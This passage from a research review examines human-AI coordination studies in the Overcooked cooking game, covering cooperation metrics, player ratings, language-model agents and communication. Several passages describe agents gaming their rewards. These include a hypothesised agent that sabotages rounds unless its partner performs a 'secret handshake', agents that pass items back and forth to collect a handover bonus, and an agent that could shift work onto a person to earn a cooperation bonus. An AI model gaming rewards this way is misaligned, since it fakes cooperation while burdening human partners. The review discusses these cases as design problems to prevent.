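Biswas and colleagues translate the game record into STRIPS, a notation from research on automated planning. It describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Here is a person passing an onion to an agent in Counter Circuit, with only the facts that matter for the handover:

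| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person puts an onion on the counter | Counter square is empty | Onion is on the counter | Counter square is empty |
| Agent picks up the onion | Onion is on the counter | Agent holds the onion | Onion is on the counter |
| Agent puts the onion in a pot | Agent holds the onion | Onion is in the pot | Agent holds the onion |

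The person's action makes it true that the onion is on the counter, and the agent needs that to be true before it can pick the onion up. The two actions form an interdependence. In symbols, there is one whenever

add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*)

where *a* is an action by one player, *b* is a later action by the other, add(*a*) is what *a* makes true and pre(*b*) is what *b* needs. The agent's second action also depends on its first, but that doesn't count because the same player did both.

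An interdependence is constructive if it passes three checks:

- The object ends up in a delivered soup.
- The giver doesn't get the object back later in the same state.
- The receiver hasn't already held the object in that state.

The onion in the table counts as a constructive handover if the pair delivers the soup. Suppose the agent picks up the onion, carries it a few steps and puts it back on the counter, and the person then takes it to the pot. The onion has changed hands twice and still ends up in a soup, but neither handover is constructive. The handover to the agent fails because the person later got the onion back, and the handover to the person fails because the person had already held it. This seems right, since the person would have done better to keep the onion.

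The same rule can exclude real help. If a person puts down a dish and the agent moves it next to the pot, the person gets the same dish back but doesn't have to walk as far. An extended version of the paper, *Who is Helping Whom?* by Biswas, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2025), discusses a similar case in a search-and-rescue game. A nurse hands over a medical kit to free up space, then takes it back and uses it to treat a victim. The extended version suggests recording the kit as "passed temporarily", so that its state changes and the handover can count.

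The measure also leaves out movement. For the cooking game, Biswas and colleagues based their list of tasks on what players can do with the "interact" key, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. An agent gets no credit for backing out of a corridor to let a person through, though the person might value that more than having the agent pick up an onion.

### Agents that ignored the onions

Biswas and colleagues first paired COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP with a scripted partner in Counter Circuit. The script placed onions on the central counter, and the agent was supposed to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. An attempt to cooperate went unanswered if the agent never used what the partner had provided. These are averages over 50 runs:

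| Agent | Points | Constructive interdependences | Attempts unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 89% |
| MEP | 43 | 0.83 | 76% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 100% |

MEP is listed with 1.83 constructive interdependences in the paper's text but 0.83 in its table. At 20 points per soup, MEP delivered about 2.2 soups per run, which takes more than six onions. It must have fetched nearly all of them from the dispenser while its partner's onions lay on the counter. According to the paper, if both cooks had followed the passing plan, there would have been 6.6 constructive interdependences for MEP and 4.4 for COLE.

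It's less clear why HSP and FCP delivered nothing, since they could have made soup without using the counter. The script may have got in their way.

Two pairs can also reach the same score with very different amounts of cooperation. When each agent played Counter Circuit with a copy of itself, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE had 10.2 constructive interdependences and HSP had 1.8. With a program that imitates people, MEP outscored COLE by 140 to 100 but had only 1.05 constructive interdependences, compared with COLE's 7.5. This second comparison is less reliable because one pair of MEP's constructive figures may be a copying error. In both kitchens, those figures are the same with the imitating program as with MEP's own copy, although the scores and the counts of non-constructive interdependences differ.

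### The same agents with people

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, 23 of whom had no experience with *Overcooked*. Five took part in a pilot and the other 31 in the main study. Each participant played 16 one-minute rounds with AI partners, and the study used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

| Kitchen | Agent | Points | Constructive interdependences | People's attempts unanswered |
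|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit (optional) | COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 70% |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 82% |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 81% |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 98% |
| Forced Coordination (required) | COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 38% |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 40% |
| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 41% |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 37% |

The agents left 70% to 98% of people's attempts to cooperate unanswered where cooperation was optional, compared with 37% to 41% where it was required. The team score had a correlation of 0.81 with constructive interdependence in the Forced Coordination kitchen but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation in Forced Coordination but not in Counter Circuit.

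The rules of the game nearly guarantee the high correlation. In Forced Coordination, every soup requires four handovers, because three onions and a dish have to cross the dividing counter. The figures in the table work out to between 3.9 and 4.0 constructive interdependences per soup for all four agents, so in that kitchen the interdependence count mostly reflects how many soups were made.

In Counter Circuit, the same division gives 0.4 handovers per soup for MEP, 0.5 for COLE, 0.7 for HSP and 0.9 for FCP. FCP had the most handovers per soup but the lowest score, so an agent can rank well on this measure and still be a weak partner.

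A correlation of 0.19 means that pairs who cooperated more scored only slightly higher, if at all. But the pairs averaged fewer than two constructive interdependences per round, which left little variation to link to the score. Pairs that passed three onions for every soup might have scored far more, but this study has too few of them to tell.

The best rounds also involved some cooperation. Biswas and colleagues point to MEP's top pairs, who scored 80 with only 1.3 constructive interdependences. Those four soups needed 12 onions and four dishes, so one cook must have handled most of the work on each soup. COLE's top pairs scored 120 with 3.8 constructive interdependences, twice COLE's average. Part of that increase comes from making more soup, but for every agent except MEP, the top pairs also had more handovers per soup.

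We can't tell from either number whether the agents helped, because the study reports no solo rounds to show what people would have scored alone. The estimate by Carroll and colleagues works out to about 45 points per 300 steps for one person in Counter Circuit. If these rounds were about that long, only COLE's pairs clearly beat a person working alone, and FCP's pairs scored half as much. The comparison is rough, because most of the students were new to the game and might have scored less than 45 alone. Still, it raises the possibility that some agents made things worse rather than just doing nothing.

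### Did players notice?

After every round, players rated six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The published paper doesn't report the ratings, but the extended version by Biswas and colleagues gives results for two of the statements.

In Counter Circuit, players rated "My partner responded to my attempts to work with them" 3.33 on average and "My partner attempted to work with me" 3.31, both significantly above the neutral value of 3. So players leaned towards saying that their partners responded, even though those partners left most attempts in that kitchen unanswered.

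The lean is weaker than the statistics suggest. The test for responsiveness (*t* = 3.04) treats 169 ratings as independent, but they come from about 31 people. If two ratings by the same person typically correlate at 0.3, the standard correction for repeated answers lowers *t* to about 2.0, which is borderline. It's safer to say that players were roughly neutral, which is still surprising if the agents were ignoring them most of the time.

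Players rated their partners as more responsive in Forced Coordination than in Counter Circuit (*p* = 0.035, from 24 people who could be compared across kitchens), which matches the game records. A halo effect from the score probably doesn't explain this, because the average score across the four agents was nearly the same in both kitchens, at 47 points in Counter Circuit and 49 in Forced Coordination. Players may therefore have noticed some of the difference in how often their partners responded, even if they didn't consider the Counter Circuit agents unresponsive.

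Some of the unanswered "attempts" probably weren't meant as attempts. The measure counts any action whose result the partner could use, so it includes putting an onion on the counter just to free one's hands. The extended version also counts putting the third onion in a pot, because the partner could then collect the soup. If the player who filled the pot serves the soup themselves, the measure may record an unanswered attempt.

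Players can also miss a refusal. Someone who leaves an onion on the central counter and walks round to fetch a dish may not see whether the agent took it. Players may also think an agent "responded" when it did something other than pick up an item, such as stepping aside as they approached, which the measure can't detect.

Biswas and colleagues add that some players preferred to work independently. Those players still had to rate whether the agent responded to their attempts to work together, and a neutral 3 is a sensible answer for someone who never tried. The questionnaire asked players whether they had tried to work with their partner, but the paper doesn't report the answers or use them to separate players who tried from those who didn't.

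The averages also combine all four agents. FCP left 98% of attempts in Counter Circuit unanswered and COLE left 70%, so players who noticed refusals should have rated FCP as less responsive than COLE. Separate averages would show whether players rated FCP lower, but its low score could also explain that.

After every round, players rated the statement "My partner contributed to the successful delivery of the soups," the questionnaire item closest to measuring who did the work. Neither version of the paper gives the ratings, so we don't know whether players who did most of the work realised it. The questionnaire had no question about which partner they would choose again.

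### Why working separately may be fine

A partner can be good even when interdependence is low. In Counter Circuit, two cooks could each fill one of the two pots and serve their own soups. If each makes two soups this way, the pair scores 80 points with no interdependence. Another pair might pass every onion across the counter, fumble half the handovers and deliver two soups. They would have six constructive interdependences and 40 points. Most players would presumably prefer the partner from the first pair, especially if they earned money for each soup.

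We would expect this from Zhang and Kambhampati's definition. When cooperation is optional, its value is the time it saves, and whether passing saves time depends on the kitchen and on how good the two cooks are at it.

Biswas and colleagues argue that passing onions is the more efficient strategy in Counter Circuit, but that it fails if the partner doesn't join in. If they are right, players who work separately make fewer soups than a pair that cooperates well. But their data don't show that people who passed more scored much more, so giving up on passing may be reasonable with the agents available now.

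Unanswered attempts to hand something over are better evidence against a partner than a low count of handovers. A low count can mean that neither cook offered the other anything, in which case nobody wasted any effort. But if a person carries three onions to the counter and the agent walks past them to the dispenser, those three trips were wasted. One player in the study by Strouse and colleagues complained about partners like this. The agent may sometimes have had a good reason, though, such as full pots or an onion already in its hands.

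Players probably differ in how they feel about working separately. Some may like a partner that keeps to its own pot, and others may want to contribute to every soup, whatever the score. Biswas and colleagues have the game record and ratings for each round, so they could compare rounds with the same agent and score but different numbers of unanswered offers. Lower ratings in rounds with more unanswered offers would be good evidence that players mind.

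### Rewarding agents for cooperating

An agent trained for the team score has little reason to learn passing when it can cook alone. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to the shadowed equilibrium problem, in which the risk of a failed attempt keeps agents from finding a better joint strategy.

Here is an invented example. An agent that works alone makes three soups. If it relies on passing, the pair makes five soups when the partner joins in and one when the partner doesn't. With a partner who joins in with probability *p*, passing is better only if

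5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3

which means *p* has to be above 50%. Early in training, partners rarely respond to an onion on the counter, so the agent learns to cook alone. Partners that learn in the same way do too, and then passing never becomes worthwhile.

To change this, Biswas and colleagues retrained FCP, MEP and HSP with an added reward for cooperation:

new reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward

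The teaming reward is based on constructive interdependences. If each interdependence counts as 1 and a soup as 20 points, passing all three onions adds 0.9 points to a soup, or less than 5%. The paper doesn't specify the scale, so the real incentive could be larger.

Each agent trained for 5 million time steps with either the new reward or the original one. With the new reward, constructive interdependence rose during training for all three agents, while the task score stayed about the same. With the original reward, interdependence barely changed. Biswas and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and report only training curves for a single weight.

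The paper reports no rounds between the retrained agents and people, so we don't know whether these agents would pick up more of what a person offers, or whether anyone would enjoy playing with them more. The check against handing objects back prevents an agent from earning rewards by passing the same onion back and forth. But an agent standing next to a pot could still earn the bonus by leaving its onion on the counter for the person to put in. This would raise the count of constructive interdependences while giving the person extra work.

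## What changes when the partner can talk?

A partner that can talk could ask the player to go clockwise or say that it is already fetching a dish, but people who are busy cooking may hardly use this. In one experiment, the teams that couldn't exchange messages had the highest average scores. In another, players rated the most talkative agent as the most intelligent, but in one kitchen none of them chose it as their favorite.

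The agents in these studies use large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. They play more complicated versions of the cooking game, often with several recipes and with orders that expire.

### How a language model cooks in real time

The main difficulty is speed. Players make about three moves per second, while a large model can take several seconds to reply, and by then the soup may have burned. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that deals with this by dividing the work among three programs, together called the Hierarchical Language Agent (HLA).

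The first program, Slow Mind, is the language model GPT-3.5. It interprets what the player says, replies, and checks whether the agent has done what the player asked. Fast Mind, a smaller language model, picks the agent's next job from 21 possible jobs, such as chopping lettuce or serving a soup. The third program, Executor, is ordinary code that finds a route and makes the moves.

If a player says "Chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", Slow Mind has to use the earlier command to infer that the player wants another chopped tomato. Meanwhile, Fast Mind acts on the player's raw words so that the agent doesn't stand still. When Slow Mind assesses the job as done, it signals Fast Mind to move on. A version without Slow Mind kept making the soup a player had requested even when it was no longer on the order list.

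Fast Mind's choice also depends on how useful each job is to the team. The program gives each available job a score:

score = log(probability from the small model) + *α* × value to the team

The weight *α* is small while the player is waiting for something and larger afterwards. In an invented example, the player has asked for lettuce. The small model gives chopping lettuce a probability of 60% and serving a finished soup 30%. Chopping has a value of 0 to the team, and serving has a value of 1. With *α* at 0.5, chopping scores −0.51 and serving −0.70, so the agent chops. If *α* rises to 1 and the probabilities stay the same, serving scores −0.20 and the agent serves the soup.

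HLA took 1.07 seconds on average to choose a job after a command, compared with 4.16 seconds for a version that used only the slow model to choose. At three moves per second, that is a delay of about three moves instead of 12.

A year later, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind CECP) tested whether language models could manage without a fast controller. When cooking alone, every model tested did worse than a simple agent that followed fixed rules. The smallest models answered quickly but mostly chose useless actions. Models that reason at length before answering were too slow.

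Zhang and colleagues therefore use rules for the fast part of their own agent, DPT-Agent. The rules keep the agent cooking, and a language model sometimes revises them. They report that DPT-Agent earned higher scores and ratings with human players than other language-model agents did. *DPMT* (2025) presents another agent that combines fast and slow processes, tested in three of HLA's four kitchens.

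### What players thought of HLA

Liu and colleagues recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 15 to each kitchen. Everyone practiced with HLA, a slow-model agent and a fast-model agent, then played one scored round with each. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Slow model only | Fast model only | HLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
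| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

HLA's lead was largest in Partition, where a wall separates the cooks and neither can fill an order alone, and in Quick, where the game runs faster and more orders are open at once.

Players again tended to prefer the agents that scored higher. They preferred HLA to each of the other agents by a margin of more than 30 percentage points. In the scored rounds, its margin over the slow-model agent reached 50 percentage points, or 75% to 25% if nobody was undecided.

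Players also preferred the fast-model agent's communication to the slow-model agent's by about 20 points, even though the slow-model agent used the more capable language model. According to their feedback, the main reason was the slow-model agent's delay in responding.

But the study can't show whether players benefited from being able to talk, because all three agents accepted commands. It compares quick responses with slow ones. To measure the value of talking, researchers need an otherwise identical partner that doesn't talk.

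### Talking in a burger kitchen

The DPT-Agent group made that comparison in an earlier study, *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They varied who could send messages and whether the agent tried to work out what the player was thinking. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer other people's beliefs and intentions. It is mutual here because the player is also trying to work out what the agent intends to do.

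The kitchen was a version of Counter Circuit with narrow aisles. Players made three kinds of burger: lettuce for 15 points, beef for 20, and beef with lettuce for 25. They lost 10 points for missing an order or serving the wrong thing, and beef left too long in the pan caught fire. The burgers share ingredients, so a player who sees the agent pick up bread can't tell which order it is working on.

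The agent followed fixed rules by default. Every 25 steps, the language model GPT-4o mini could override them with a short piece of code, such as an instruction to put out a fire if there is one. The condition prevents the agent from acting on an instruction that is out of date by the time it arrives.

Every 75 steps, or about six times in a 500-step round, the theory-of-mind module sent the same model a separate prompt to describe the player's habits in under 100 words and suggest how the agent should adjust. In the paper's example, the model inferred that the player went for the most urgent orders and liked to prepare ingredients first, particularly bread. The agent used this description when choosing jobs and writing messages. With the module switched off, the agent could still cook and respond to messages.

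Before testing with people, the researchers tried both versions with a rule-based partner. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it, over ten rounds each. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but a standard test on the published averages and standard deviations gives *p* ≈ 0.12, so the module may not have made much difference to how well the agent played.

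Eighty people at a university then took part, and the researchers kept the data from 68. They assigned each participant to one of four groups, in which both partners, only the player, only the agent, or nobody could send messages. Everyone played three rounds with each of two versions of the agent. Participants could tell the versions apart by color but didn't know what the difference was. Players sent messages by clicking one of 11 buttons, mostly requests of the form "We need" followed by an item. The agent could write any sentence of fewer than ten words.

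The table shows the average of each player's best score in three rounds, and the average rating, from 1 to 5, of the statement "I feel agent understand me". ToM stands for the theory-of-mind module.

| Who could send messages | Score without ToM | Score with ToM | Felt understood without ToM | Felt understood with ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Player only | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
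| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

### Feeling understood without scoring more

The module didn't significantly change the score in any group. But Zhang and colleagues report that players felt that the agent with the module understood them better (*p* < 0.001), by about a third of a standard deviation. Players also felt that they understood this agent slightly better, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

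The module also changed the agent's behavior slightly, raising its share of the work on delivered burgers by two percentage points. Many players said they judged whether the agent understood them by how well its actions fitted theirs, for example whether it avoided repeating a job they were already doing. That is reasonable, though a well-designed set of rules could also give the impression of understanding.

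According to the text, players in every group felt better understood with the module, but the table of ratings shows the opposite for the group in which only the player could send messages. Swapping that group's two figures raises the average improvement across all 68 players from 0.08 to 0.28 points, which fits the reported effect much better. A copying error therefore seems likely, but we can't be sure.

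The other ratings don't show a general improvement. The average for working "fluently together" was slightly lower with the module, at 3.79 compared with 3.85. The paper says the module made the game seem easier in the two groups where players could send messages, but in the table, both groups gave lower ratings with the module to the statement that it was easy to score high.

At the end, players said which agent understood them better, which they understood better, which they worked better with and which they preferred. The vast majority gave the same answer to all four questions. As with the ratings of PIP, this could be a halo effect. In three of the four groups, players who scored higher tended to prefer the agent with the module, but none of these relationships was statistically significant.

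### What a message costs

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues say that communication significantly affected the score, but they don't report the test. Teams that could send messages both ways scored about 15 points less than teams that couldn't send any, which is less than one beef burger is worth. The difference has a *t* value of about 1.5 or 1.6 when calculated separately for each version of the agent, so it isn't significant for either. The groups also consisted of different people. It's safer to conclude that talking didn't help than that it lowered the score.

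There is somewhat better evidence that two-way messaging caused mistakes. Teams with two-way messaging averaged 0.77 more mistakes (missed orders, wrong dishes and fires) than teams in which only the player could send messages (*p* < 0.01).

Most players who could send messages sent fewer than one per round on average. They said sending messages added to their workload and hurt their play. In the groups where the agent could write, the vast majority of players found it hard to pay attention to its messages and watched its actions instead. Some who read the messages said they saved work, because players could skip a job the agent had already claimed. Others noticed that the agent's actions didn't match its messages.

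It isn't surprising that players stayed quiet. They moved with the keyboard but had to click the message buttons with a mouse, so asking for a plate meant interrupting their cooking. Suppose that clicking takes two seconds, and that a player saves five seconds if the message gets the agent to bring a plate. If *p* is the probability that the message changes what the agent does, it saves time on average only if

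5*p* > 2

which means *p* has to be above 40%. If the agent would have brought the plate anyway four times out of five, *p* can't be more than 20%, and the player is better off saying nothing. An agent that is good at reading a player's actions therefore leaves less for the player to say.

The buttons also didn't cover movement, one of the most useful topics. In a ring-shaped layout with narrow aisles, players might want to agree on a direction or ask the agent to back up, but the buttons were only for items, emergencies such as fires, and praise or criticism. Players may have sent few messages partly because the buttons let them say so little.

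HLA's players could speak aloud, which leaves both hands free, or pause the game and type. Pausing keeps most of the time spent communicating from affecting the score. If a team pauses for 30 seconds to plan and then cooks for a minute, it has used 90 seconds, but its score reflects only the minute of cooking. Scores from games with a pause button therefore don't show whether talking is worthwhile when the clock keeps running.

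### Do busy players want to lead?

A player with too much to do might want the agent to take charge, or might find it easier to give orders than to follow them. Zhang (2026) investigated this in *Working Easier or Working Harder?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University. The study had 27 participants, and Zhang calls the results exploratory.

The thesis adapted DPT-Agent's kitchen and gave the agent two modes. In one, the agent assigned jobs to the player, and in the other, the player gave the instructions. Players could click a button to ask for the other mode, but the button had no effect in the last two of the four rounds. The thesis measured mental load with a workload questionnaire and an eye tracker, since pupils tend to widen when people think harder.

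Players under higher load tended to prefer leading. The thesis inferred preference from clicks of the button, and found that players favored the agent's lead 32.5% of the time when they reported low load and 25.0% when they reported high load. When load was measured by pupil size instead, the figures were 55.7% and 18.9%. The average score differed by about eight points between the modes, which was not significant.

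The thesis reports *p* values below 0.001 for both patterns, but it treats 79,600 moments of play as independent when they came from only 27 people. If any two moments from the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction for repeated measurements reduces the 79,600 moments to the equivalent of about 54 independent observations, and neither pattern would be close to significant.

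The results also give little evidence of what one person wants as the kitchen gets busier. About 97% of the variation in average pupil size between rounds came from differences between people, and only 3% from changes in the same person. So the thesis mostly compares people whose pupils were wider throughout with people whose pupils were narrower. The two measures of load were also inconsistent, since players who reported more load tended to have slightly narrower pupils.

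The players' comments suggest that temperament affects how people feel about the agent. One participant, who preferred to work independently, plated a burger and then complained "AI steals my order" when the agent served it. Two others coordinated easily with the agent and called it a teammate, although one preferred to lead and the other to follow.

### How often should the partner talk?

*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024, a different team from HLA's) varied how much the agent talked. The inactive agent never talked, and the passive agent replied only when the player made a request. The active agent also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, and the superactive agent gave the player instructions for every small job.

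Sixteen people played one-minute rounds with each of the four agents in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen, 192 rounds in total. They could discuss strategy with the agent in their own words, and could also ask it to get out of the way. The game paused during these discussions, so players didn't lose cooking time.

The best amount of talking depended on the kitchen. In the easy kitchen, the passive agent's teams scored significantly more than the others. In the medium kitchen, the superactive agent did better than the passive one. In the hard kitchen, the active and superactive agents, which offered advice without being asked, did better than the other two, and the active agent did best. Some players in the hard kitchen said they were smarter than the agent or had to give it long instructions.

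These results are only suggestive. A correct soup was worth 53 points, and the average score was 53.6 in the easy kitchen and 27.3 in the hard one. Most teams therefore delivered very few soups in a minute, and one soup more or less could change a team's score greatly. The paper also gives two different figures for the passive agent in the easy kitchen, 83.6 in one place and "close to 40" in another.

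Advice may help more when players don't know what to do. In an easy kitchen, they can usually see that they need to pick up an onion without being told.

### Better coordination or a better impression?

Players rated an agent as more intelligent the more it talked, and their trust ratings followed a similar trend. But they didn't necessarily want to play with the agent that talked most. In the easy kitchen, over half the players preferred the inactive agent, even though its teams scored the lowest there. In one kitchen, the superactive agent's teams scored almost twice as much as the passive agent's, but nine of the 16 players preferred the passive agent and none preferred the superactive one.

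Players' preference for the passive agent is one of the clearest cases in these cooking studies of people turning down a higher-scoring partner, though the sample was very small. If players had chosen at random, the chance of nine or more picking the passive agent would have been less than 1%. But the study had 12 combinations of agent and kitchen, so the chance of a result like this in at least one of them was higher.

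Liu and colleagues suggest that people enjoy a task most when its difficulty matches their skill, so players would welcome help in a hard kitchen but find it a nuisance in an easy one. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.93 between players' ratings of their engagement and satisfaction, and conclude that engagement caused the satisfaction. However, both ratings came from the same survey, so a halo effect could also explain the correlation. The reported *p* value of 0.00275 also fits a correlation across about seven data points, not 192 rounds. They may have averaged satisfaction at each of the seven engagement levels, which would hide most of the variation between players.

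A simpler possible explanation is that players recognized that the superactive agent was clever but disliked being told what to do every few seconds. A player who wanted an agent to do its share of the work quietly would rate a quiet agent as less intelligent but choose it again.

The language models in these human studies are now old. Newer ones should give better advice, so players may no longer complain that the agent is less smart than they are. But players would still have to read or listen to the advice while cooking, and they might find constant instructions just as unpleasant.

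*CollabBench* (2026) includes a prompt for grading how well an assistant interacts with a player in the cooking game, regardless of whether the pair completes the task. The grader receives a profile of the player and checks, for example, whether the assistant answers questions promptly and follows up on earlier instructions. Such grades could help developers find poor replies, but they don't replace asking players. An assistant that answers every question promptly could get a good grade from someone reading the transcript and still annoy a player who is trying to stop food from burning.

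Researchers could test whether talk improves coordination or only the impression of it. An agent would send accurate messages about its plans in some rounds, and messages copied from a different round in the rest. It would cook the same way throughout and take no requests. If only the accurate messages raised the score, players would be using the information. If both kinds made the agent seem equally intelligent and neither raised the score, players would mainly be responding to the fact that it talked.

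## How do players rate AI partners next to human ones?

Of the cooking studies covered here, only one had players rate a human and an AI teammate from the same rounds, and the players trusted the human more. In another, players delivered more soups with an agent than with an expert human, but the paper reports ratings only for the agents. Players in both studies knew which partner was human, which may have influenced their ratings along with how the partners played.

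### An agent trained for different habits

CoMeDi was the agent that outscored the expert, but GOAT and CECP later beat it. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) designed CoMeDi for players who divide up the work in different ways, in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The researchers first trained one pair of agents together, then trained a second pair that earned points for playing well together but lost points if its members also played well with the first pair. Two agents that take different routes to the same pot can usually still cook together, so a new route alone doesn't count as a new strategy.

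This gives agents a reason to cheat. An agent could start each round by leaving a plate in an odd place. If its partner picks up the plate, the agent treats it as its usual partner and cooks normally. If not, the agent sabotages the round. The new pair then seems to have a very different strategy, even though it has only learned a secret handshake.

To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues added practice rounds that start with a random mixture of moves from both pairs. Partway through, the agent is back with its usual partner and earns points for the rest of the round. It can't tell in advance when this will happen, so sabotage becomes expensive. Each new pair learned to maximize

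score together − 0.5 × score with the most compatible earlier pair + score after a mixed start

CoMeDi then learned to play with a copy of itself while imitating eight pairs produced this way.

### What players thought of CoMeDi

The 25 participants came from Prolific and received a flat payment. They played in Cramped Room, then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen, they cooked alone twice and then played two 40-second rounds with each of four agents, in random order. One of the agents, XP, was like CoMeDi but without the mixed starts. Another, ADAP, learned from pairs that only had to choose different actions from one another. The table shows the average number of soups.

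| Partner | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| XP | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher than the other three agents in both kitchens. Players also rated each agent on eight seven-point items: whether it followed their lead, blocked them, acted consistently, acted reasonably, seemed human-like, earned their trust and was better than them at the game, and whether they would like to play with it again. CoMeDi had the best ratings on every item in Coordination Ring, but Sarkar and colleagues report no significance tests for them.

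Players' willingness to play again followed the score here, but so did their answers about consistency and human-likeness, which could be another halo effect.

The ratings for following the player's lead also need careful interpretation, because CoMeDi has no memory of earlier moves. One player still wrote that it adapted "like he can see into the future". CoMeDi can respond to where the player is now, but it may abandon a way of working that the two have settled into. Sarkar and colleagues think this is why another player complained that it broke the "flow" after a while.

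Players also interpreted similar behavior differently. In Cramped Room, one player wrote that the self-play agent "trusted me more than the others" because it waited for them to fetch the plate and deliver the soup. Another called XP "lazy" for holding a plate while they cooked.

These differences may partly reflect how people like to divide the work. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of the eight training strategies best matched the situations that arose with each player. In Coordination Ring, 20 players mostly matched one strategy, and the other five were split between two others. In Cramped Room, the two largest groups had 16 and eight players. But the agent, CoMeDi, helped create those situations, so the matches partly reflect its behavior as well as the players'.

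### Was CoMeDi better than a human partner?

Eight other people played in person with an expert who had trained to adapt to different styles of play. They averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring, compared with 3.68 for the online players paired with CoMeDi (*p* = 0.045). CoMeDi also outscored the expert in Cramped Room, but that wasn't especially hard, since XP did too.

Sarkar and colleagues describe CoMeDi as surpassing human-level performance. That is a strong claim to base on one expert and eight players, especially in Coordination Ring, where the *p* value is just below 0.05. The online and in-person players may also have differed in skill, equipment or motivation.

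The eight players met the expert after playing with all the agents, and that extra practice should have helped the expert. These players had also played with CoMeDi, and their scores with it would allow a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't give those scores.

It also gives no questionnaire ratings for the expert, reporting only that players called this partner "very good" and noticed their fast reflexes, so we don't know whether anyone would have chosen CoMeDi over the expert. The human-likeness ratings also have no ratings of a human partner to compare against. Neither do those for CECP, which Zhang and colleagues compared only with other agents. Players might not give even a real person a 7 for human-likeness if that person kept getting in the way.

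### What it means to steer a team

Sheng and Paleja collected ratings of human teammates in a study of Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), a method in which an agent tries to lead its team into better ways of working. The agent can steer people only through its actions in the kitchen.

In the first of three training stages, Sheng and Paleja train five teams of agents. Each agent earns a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely, within the next four steps, to take the action that would change the kitchen the most, such as using an onion the agent has just handed over.

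They chose this bonus because rewarding handovers directly can backfire. In simulations of a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, ordinary agents averaged 105 points, agents with the influence bonus averaged 156, and agents with a handover bonus averaged 48. Some agents in the last group kept passing items back and forth.

In the second stage, a program learns to look at the last 20 steps of play and estimate which of the five teams they resemble. The third stage uses those estimates to calculate the quality of the current play:

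*Q* = *p*₁*S*₁ + *p*₂*S*₂ + … + *p*₅*S*₅

Each *p* is the probability that the play matches a particular team, and each *S* is that team's score, from 0 to 1. The agent earns points for soup plus half of any increase in *Q* over the next ten steps.

In an invented example with two teams, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4. If the current play has a 20% chance of matching the stronger team, *Q* is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. If that chance rises to 50% ten steps later, *Q* rises to 0.65 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.075. There is no penalty if *Q* falls.

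The agent stops learning before it meets people, but it still uses recent play to choose its actions.

### Two people and one agent

The human study had 30 participants. Ten each played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Everyone played with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA in random order, on three layouts per agent: Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages. In Pipeline, ingredients need more handovers to reach a pot.

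The game advanced only when every player had chosen an action, so the agents couldn't win by being faster. Players also had time to think, unlike in most of the other studies. They weren't allowed to talk.

These are the two settings in which IBTS scored significantly more than both other agents:

| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
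| Two people, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In training, these agents earned points for filling pots and collecting soup as well as for deliveries, so a complete soup was worth 34 points. If the human scores used the same rules, IBTS led MEP by about one soup in each of these settings.

IBTS had no significant advantage in the other four settings. Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons in each setting, but there were 12 comparisons in total. If they had corrected for all 12, only the lead over GAMMA in Pipeline would remain significant. The *p* value for that lead is the smallest a standard two-sided version of the test can give with ten players, which implies that all ten scored more with IBTS.

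### Did players rate the human higher?

After three games with each agent, players filled out a five-point questionnaire on fluency, trust, satisfaction and work balance. Sheng and Paleja report that IBTS generally compared well with the other agents, but that people trusted all the AI teammates less than their human teammate. They plot the average ratings but do not test the differences statistically.

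The team score can't easily explain the gap in trust, because the human and the agent played in the same games and shared every score. This is an advantage over studies in which each partner plays in separate rounds. Players may still have credited the human for good rounds and blamed the agent for bad ones.

Human teammates had other advantages, though. Players kept the same human teammate for all nine games but played with each agent for only three. Nine of the ten pairs were also in the same room, so they could exchange looks and gestures even though they couldn't talk.

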